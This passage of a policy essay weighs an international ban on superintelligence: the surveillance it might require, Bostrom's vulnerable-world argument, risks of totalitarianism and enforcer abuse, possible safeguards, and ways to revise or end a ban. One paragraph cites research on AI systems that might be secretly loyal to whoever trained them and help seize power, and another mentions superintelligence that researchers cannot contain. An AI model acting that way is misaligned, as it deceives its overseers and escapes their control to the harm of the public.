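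The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

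Officials would have to monitor personal computers if people could train a dangerous model on one. At the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would need only one chip in a little over ten years. Monitoring could become necessary much sooner if someone released a dangerous model that was already trained. Officials would then have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, and Scher and colleagues expect controlling use to be more invasive. Even China has hesitated to go this far. In 2009 it ordered manufacturers to supply filtering software with every new computer, but dropped the requirement for home users after protests.

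The research ban would restrict what tens of thousands of specialists may study and publish now, so that governments don't have to monitor billions of computer users later. If the restrictions failed to slow progress, governments could end up monitoring those users as well.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks when extreme surveillance might be necessary. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce a black ball, which will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15%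 of humanity.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Extreme policing would be necessary if one person could cause mass destruction with materials that were already everywhere. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb and no punishment would deter them, the police would have to stop all of the roughly 8,000 such people in the world before they acted.

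Other dangers come from the incentives of governments. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state attacked first, monitoring citizens more closely would do little good, and Bostrom thinks it could even make war between states more likely. States would need an institution that could hold them to an agreement. He gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example of this problem. His argument therefore supports strong inspections between states much more than monitoring of citizens, as long as building superintelligence takes a huge data centre. If a laptop were enough, his argument would support monitoring citizens.

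Bostrom sketches a surveillance system called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI software examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. It would also defeat encryption, because officers could see what people typed.

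Bostrom gave the surveillance system a deliberately Orwellian name, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government, like any singleton, would be a single point of failure. He also discusses building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody might later put it to full use. He takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

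*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions whether we must assume technology will keep developing. The point about motives is weaker for superintelligence than for bombs, because someone might build a superintelligence sincerely believing it was safe. The point about development is more useful, because a research ban is meant to stop one line of development, and if it worked, nobody would need the surveillance tags.

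Another critic, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, at first treated Bostrom's proposal as a general cure for dangerous technology. After a reader objected, the critic accepted that Bostrom offers a consideration in favour of surveillance rather than a final verdict. Both sides agree that totalitarianism would be terrible, but they disagree about whether it is a bigger risk than a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

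### Could a ban lead to stable totalitarianism?

In a book chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He argues that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could be helping to bring about this worse catastrophe.

In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Killings in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Even so, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

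According to *Stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian regime would need to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition and internal resistance, in order to last. An AI ban could help with some of this. If the United States and China agreed to stop everyone else's advanced AI projects, they would remove one source of competition. A system for finding hidden researchers could also find dissidents.

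The MIRI draft proposes far less than a world government. Its technical body would have no army, no power to tax citizens, and no authority over anything but AI and chips. People could still move between countries with very different laws. Caplan's warning applies much more directly to a worldwide system for monitoring personal computers, which would need the same powers in every country and would not work if any country offered a refuge from it. Bostrom makes a similar point when he compares a state that refused such surveillance on privacy grounds to one that shelters pirates.

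### MIRI's comparison

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of their agreement, including concentrating AI chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers. They also consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible. They argue that the alternative would be worse, because a race might leave a handful of people in sole control of a superintelligence. They add that many of the necessary powers already exist, since the American government conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

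On the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, the page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* calls one more prohibited research programme "a drop in the bucket" for governments that already regulate so much. It says a ban imposed today would not have to intrude much on ordinary people, but concedes that AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

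Research on AI and political power gives the comparison some support. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let someone seize a country without the soldiers and officials it has required until now, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people might obey a single leader or be secretly loyal to whoever trained them. A ban that kept AI below the level needed to replace them would preserve their power to refuse. *Keep The Future Human*, which argues against building superintelligence, also asks readers to imagine mass surveillance by AI far more powerful than today's.

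In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discusses such an agreement. The introduction assumes that superintelligence would give unprecedented power to whoever controlled it, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could control it. The argument about tyranny therefore matters mostly to people who are less pessimistic about alignment than they are.

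### Does the comparison hold after forty years?

A race to build advanced AI might take only a few years to settle who rules, whereas a ban would carry a smaller risk of dictatorship every year it lasted. Suppose a race had a 20% chance of ending in permanent dictatorship, and a ban had a 0.5% chance each year of letting its enforcers seize lasting power. The ban's total risk would pass 20% after about 45 years. At 1% a year, that would take about 22 years, and at 0.1%, more than 220.

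These numbers are invented, and the real risk would change over time. It might start very low, while inspectors visited only data centres, and rise steeply if they had to monitor homes. Governments could still use permitted AI to analyse phone calls and camera footage, so the same inspection powers would become more useful to a tyrant each decade. If the ban eventually collapsed into a race, the world would have run both risks. But people might use the time to build better protections against tyranny, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want a pause.

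A human dictatorship that grew out of a ban might be easier to overthrow than one with a superintelligence. A ban could therefore be safer even if it made a dictatorship somewhat more likely.

MIRI's comparison seems sound for a ban that lasts a decade or two and only has to watch large sites and a limited number of researchers. It is much less convincing for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote If Anyone Builds It, seem to agree. The book's *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers "No", and adds that a permanent regime would probably take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities".

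### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Even a ban that left ordinary people alone would give its enforcers considerable power over other governments. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would set the budget and appoint the technical body's director to a four-year term, renewable once. The two governments could recall the director at any time if both agreed, and either could block the renewal.

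The two governments would also judge complaints, including those about their own military strikes. India, Japan and the European states would have no vote, though the Council could invite some of them to its discussions.

Access to information would be just as uneven. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, including the location of every country's large clusters, while other members would have no equivalent right. This information would be valuable to American and Chinese companies and, in a war, to both countries' armed forces. The draft forbids unauthorised disclosure of secrets, but the two governments most tempted to misuse the information would be in charge of enforcing that rule.

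Anyone who held shut-off keys could use them for purposes other than enforcing the ban. Suppose the United States and China held the keys and were both in a trade dispute with the European Union. They could declare that they could not verify what some European data centres were doing and disable the chips there, and no European government could veto it.

Research censors would have a less visible kind of power. The technical body would decide which research to ban, and its director could widen the restrictions immediately for thirty days. Outside researchers might be unable to argue that banning a method was a mistake, because explaining the method would break the rules. Officials would have little reason to permit a paper whose safety was uncertain, since they would be blamed if it proved dangerous and get no credit if it proved useful.

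American agencies have imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography, and until 1996 the government controlled encryption exports as if they were weapons. Bostrom notes that several agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption, which now protects ordinary banking. He also finds that scientists' attempts to censor themselves have been largely ineffective, though he acknowledges that a completely successful attempt would leave no public record.

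The enforcers might also control what comes after the ban. *Alignment to Evil* says governments would probably set the terms for ending a shutdown, and warns that authoritarians could capture the project then allowed to build superintelligence. Officials who already had the keys, the experts and the remaining large clusters would be well placed to capture it.

### Which safeguards would work?

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting each power to a narrow purpose, sharing control among several countries, and requiring transparency. Courts could also check these powers. The American experience with telephone records shows how such protections can fail and later be restored.

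After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, because a few of them might turn out to matter. The public learned of the court's decision only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked it. An independent oversight board later reported that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The relevance requirement and the secret court had failed to prevent the abuse, which ended after nine years because of a leak, a public audit and a ruling by an open court.

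**Narrow mandates.** The phone-records case suggests that a mandate should list the permitted methods as well as the purpose. A mandate that said only "prevent superintelligence" could justify almost any search, so it should specify methods such as measuring the power use of declared data centres. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, such as computing power and current AI, which have many ordinary uses. A mandate to prohibit superintelligence need not give officials general authority over all its precursors. But as algorithms improved, more everyday technology would become a precursor, and officials would have good reasons to ask for more authority.

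**Split authority.** Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He also suggests showing anonymised footage of a suspicious act to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves investigation. An AI ban could apply the same principle by having separate institutions hold the register of chips, the shut-off keys and the list of researchers. However, every extra approval gives a violator another chance to find someone who will protect them. It would make sense to require few approvals for inspecting a data centre and many for searching a home or suppressing a paper.

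**Published audits.** The IAEA must keep industrial secrets, yet it publishes regular, detailed reports. The technical body could likewise publish how many researchers it interviewed, how many papers it blocked, and how often appeals succeeded. The MIRI draft does not require this. It lets the director release detailed findings from model tests if doing so may reduce the risk of human extinction, but that test is poorly suited to deciding whether to reveal an abuse of power. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing the rules that intelligence agencies use for shared information. Under those rules, an agency may need permission from whoever supplied a secret before showing it even to an oversight body, so auditors could be denied the most important files.

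**Courts.** The draft creates no court, so a company or researcher would have no way to challenge the Council. Existing courts can sometimes fill this gap. A UN Security Council committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the freeze because he had never had a fair chance to answer the evidence. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Judges could protect researchers in the same way, but only in countries where the government obeys them. Chinese researchers could not expect a Chinese court to overrule the Communist Party on a matter of national security.

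All four safeguards work better when the enforcers watch few people. A data-centre company can afford lawyers. Auditors can examine a few thousand interviews with researchers, but they could not meaningfully review software that examined billions of computers every second. Drafters could therefore prohibit the enforcers from monitoring personal computers. If laptops became powerful enough to build a dangerous system, governments would have to amend the ban openly or admit that they could no longer enforce it.

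## How could a mistaken ban be revised?

Governments could mistakenly ban AI that was safe, keep a ban after researchers had removed the danger, or make a ban too broad or too narrow. Any procedure for correcting these mistakes would also make it easier to lift a ban that was still needed, so drafters have to decide whether they are more worried about keeping a mistaken ban or losing a necessary one.

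### How each mistake might go unnoticed

If the banned systems were safe all along, people might never find out. A ban that works stops anyone from building a superintelligence, so no catastrophe would follow whether or not the danger was real. Officials could therefore enforce a pointless ban for fifty years and count it as a success.

Supporters of a ban that was justified at first may not notice when the danger has passed and the ban has become a mistake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a brief pause could turn into a "de facto permaban". He compares leaders to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Each time the date for lifting the ban arrives, they think "not today". This could happen even if every leader were consistent, because healthy people in middle age can accept a wait of a few decades, and by then a new group of healthy,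 middle-aged leaders may have its own reasons for delay. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international body could keep extending the ban.

A ban may set its limit on training too high or too low. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set their limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous. The House version of the American bill sets a limit ten times higher. A misplaced limit is the easiest mistake to correct, because inspectors can test models just below it. If those models are consistently harmless, governments can raise the limit a little and test again.

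### What a mistake would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI and be costly for industry and financial markets. The largest claimed loss is medical. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence aligned with human interests could cure disease and reverse ageing, and notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it then increases life expectancy if

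(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

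| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting gains little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high. If that risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years.

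On these assumptions, a ban lasting many decades would usually be a mistake. But Bostrom points out that better medicine from another source would make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years. The MIRI draft allows specialised medical AI, which could reduce the harm of delay during a ban.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only the length and quality of the lives of people alive today. Häggström cares about future generations too, and he thinks most people do not want what Bostrom's calculation assumes they want. He expects that most would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's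 population.

Bostrom says that he left future generations for later work and that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström's point about consent still stands, but it also raises a problem for supporters of a ban. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for people who cannot wait.

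Longtermists, however, who give great weight to the interests of people in the distant future, are more willing to accept delay if it reduces the risk of extinction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises and then disputes an older argument of Bostrom's for this view. He argued that if humanity spread through space, more than 10²³ people might eventually live, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh billions of lives saved by faster progress. By that reasoning, a ban that lasted a century too long would do very little harm compared with extinction.

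A ban that never ended could prevent nearly everything longtermists hope for. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a very stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future. The paper adds that an institution that halted technological progress might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily stop space travel. Still, longtermists have much more reason to worry that people could never lift a ban than that they might lift it ten years late.

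### Supporters who want the ban to end

Leading supporters of a ban agree that it should not be permanent. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a monitoring regime neither can nor should last forever. With enough time, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody would evade the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares also want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

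Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred off-ramp, a planned way for the ban to end, is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent. The resulting researchers would be so capable that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it really would. Yudkowsky and Soares hope such people could build a safe superintelligence at the first attempt, without the trial and error that science normally relies on.

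This would take a long time. A child born in 2035 with engineered genes would not turn 30 until 2065. Nobody yet knows how to raise intelligence that far, and some countries, such as Switzerland, would also have to lift their bans on altering the genes of embryos.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a shorter delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group recommends rather than predicts, American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". Under their plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The MIRI draft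 would give up much more of that growth because it stops general-purpose AI at a far lower level.

The best-known public call for a ban includes conditions for ending it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement asking governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

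The statement makes these two conditions necessary for lifting the ban but not sufficient, so governments could meet both and still keep it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an unequivocal demand for a global ban rather than a temporary pause.

### Who would decide that the conditions hold?

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for ending their agreement open, but they suggest several: a successful record in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

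| Condition | Who might certify it | Could evidence be gathered during a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods work | An international panel of researchers | Partly, on permitted models |
| Scientists broadly agree | A survey or an elected panel | Yes, but they might lack experience with advanced systems |
| The public accepts the risk | National referendums | Yes |
| Misuse controls and a monitored project are ready | Inspectors from rival states | Mostly, through trials with weaker AI |
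| Enhanced researchers are capable enough | Independent judges checking their predictions | Yes, on ordinary engineering projects |

Governments could argue for years over the word "broad" in the October 2025 statement. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 10%, governments would disagree about whether this was a broad consensus. The choice of experts would also matter. By then, many of the people who understood advanced AI best might work for the body enforcing the ban. Some might be reluctant to abolish their own jobs, while others might be impatient to build the systems they had studied for years.

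Public acceptance is easier to measure, but poll results depend on the question asked. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until there was proof, apparently of its safety, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Anyone holding a vote on lifting the ban would have to explain what proof meant. No institution can hold a worldwide referendum, so the governments running the ban would probably rely on national votes, but China does not hold free ones.

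Without breaking the ban, judges could test enhanced researchers by comparing their forecasts about bridges or power stations with what happened. But accurate forecasts would not prove that the researchers could align a superintelligence. Ordinary officials would eventually have to trust people much more intelligent than themselves on that question, because they could not check the answer.

### Evidence while the research is banned

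Researchers can study existing models and, under the MIRI draft, train new ones under supervision up to the limit. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the AI 2040 plan as a way for both countries to take the time they need to become confident in their systems. But weaker systems may not have the problems that matter. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure.

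Bostrom expects the most useful evidence to come from the advanced system itself. He predicts a "safety windfall", a few weeks or months of very rapid progress once researchers can study a system capable of human-level work and use it in their research. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there before wider use. People disagree about how dangerous that would be. A ban on building such a system deprives researchers of the best evidence if they could have contained it, but building one they can't contain could cause the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

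Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people doing even apparently safe research on today's models would learn enough to build much more efficient ones long before they learned enough to align them. An inspector might then have to forbid the research that was meant to allow the ban to end.

In an illustrative scenario from Gan's model, unrestricted development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each year of safety research multiplies the remaining hazard by 0.36, which lowers that chance to about 39% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three, ignoring dangers during the wait. If a ban slowed the research to a tenth of that speed, reaching 6% would take thirty years. The model's figures are assumptions, but they suggest that a badly designed research ban could greatly prolong the danger it was meant to give people time to reduce.

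Waiting is also risky because existing systems remain in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* compares the risk from a month of that use with how much a month of research would reduce the risk of later development. Once the first is larger, further delay increases the total risk.

Genetic engineering offers a precedent for gathering evidence under restrictions. In 1974 leading biologists called a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. American guidelines in 1976 allowed many of them in secure laboratories. Researchers then put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria much less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s regulators had removed most of the restrictions. But the biologists could test a dangerous case on mice inside a sealed building, and nobody knows how to run a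 similarly contained test of a superintelligence.

### Sunset clauses, reviews, exceptions and one-way rules

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In 1994, the United States banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years, and Congress let the ban lapse in 2004 without having to decide that the weapons had become safe. An AI ban could lapse the same way during an election or a budget dispute, and companies would know the date years ahead and prepare to race.

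A sudden end to a ban would be especially dangerous if hardware had kept improving. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a five-year pause would end with about 1,000 times as much computing power as there was at the start. Governments could avoid some of this danger by raising the training limit in steps, perhaps threefold at a time, and testing the new models before each increase. A sunset clause would suit lists of banned research methods better than the ban on superintelligence itself. Every few years, officials would have to justify keeping each method on the list, and if they couldn't, researchers could use it again.

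With a scheduled review, the ban continues unless governments change it. The MIRI draft provides for a review every three years, and in Gan's model, countries decide at public review dates whether to keep cooperating. Scheduled reviews avoid accidental expiry, but officials can keep a ban out of habit. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which test results would lead to looser or tighter rules.

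Bostrom's model of safety testing supports setting conditions for lifting a ban rather than a date. In the model, the initial risk from an advanced system is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%. Each time researchers reduce the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and to wait after failures. The tests are crude, since a system whose risk stayed at 20% would pass five in a row about a third of the time. Testing helps only if leaders are willing to act on the results.

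A review could also end the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear of a rival's secret project. In Gan's example, a commitment to do matching, verified safety research would keep cooperation worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Both periods are shorter than the 60-month pause in the AI 2040 plan.

Licensed exceptions would let researchers collect evidence while the general ban continued. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. An AI treaty could similarly allow a few joint laboratories to train models above the limit and publish what they learned about safety. Those laboratories would also be the most tempting places to steal a model or begin breaking out of the treaty.

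One-way rules make tightening easier than loosening, which makes sense if building a superintelligence too early would be much worse than building it too late. The director's thirty-day emergency powers in the MIRI draft are one example. American law on household appliances goes further and forbids the Energy Department to weaken an efficiency standard it has already issued. In 2004 an appeals court used that rule to block a weaker standard for air conditioners. Congress can still change the law if a standard proves mistaken. An AI ban would also need a way to loosen its limits, because otherwise any excessive limit would be permanent.

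| Device | If nobody acts | Mistake it helps correct | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The ban ends | An unnecessary or outdated ban | A needed ban lapses |
| Scheduled review | The ban continues | Any, if the reviewers can act | Renewal out of habit |
| Licensed research | The ban continues | Any, by supplying evidence | Theft or breakout |
| Easier tightening | The line stays put | A line set too high | A line set too low stays there |

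Bostrom thinks a rule that allowed advanced AI once it met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he also thinks governments would struggle to write precise enough standards. He worries most about a strict international prohibition, because it would stop AI development everywhere and governments could not learn from a country that had chosen differently.

### Requiring two governments to agree

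The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese agreement to end the ban. Suppose that at each review, each government has a 5% chance of agreeing to lift a ban that is still needed and a 60% chance of agreeing to lift one that is outdated. If they judge independently, requiring both to agree reduces the chance of lifting a needed ban to 0.05² = 0.25% and the chance of lifting an outdated one to 0.6² = 36%.

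The two governments would not really judge independently. They would read the same research, hear from similar companies and perhaps consult the same AI models. If p is the chance that one government agrees and ρ is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that both agree is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Wrongly lift a needed ban | Rightly lift an outdated ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 36% |
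| 0.2 | 1.2% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% |

Even a moderate correlation between the judgements removes much of the protection. At a correlation of 0.5, wrongly lifting the ban is about ten times as likely as it would be with independent judgements, while rightly lifting it is only a third more likely. Governments could reduce the correlation by using separate research teams and different tests, and by having each team reach its verdict before seeing the other's.

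The effect grows over repeated reviews. With ten independent reviews over thirty years, one government acting alone would have a 40% chance of lifting a needed ban at some point. Requiring both governments to agree would cut this to 2.5%, but it would also delay the end of an outdated ban by an average of about 3.3 years.

Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths that delay might cause. If superintelligence would prevent every death, 3.3 years of waiting would lead to about 207 million deaths. If wrongly lifting the ban would kill all eight billion people, the second government's veto would save about three billion lives on average in a world where AI stayed dangerous for the whole thirty years. On those assumptions, the veto is worth having unless the chance that AI is safe is already at least 94%. If wrongly lifting the ban had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, that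 threshold would fall to about 59%.

The calculation probably understates how long an outdated ban would last, because a government that refused at one review would often have the same reasons at the next. It might also refuse because it was behind in AI and expected its rival to benefit more, or because the two countries couldn't agree on who would run the new project. Drafters could require both governments to approve superintelligence but let an expert panel approve small increases in the training limit. A small increase would be easier to reverse, provided the new models stayed inside supervised laboratories.
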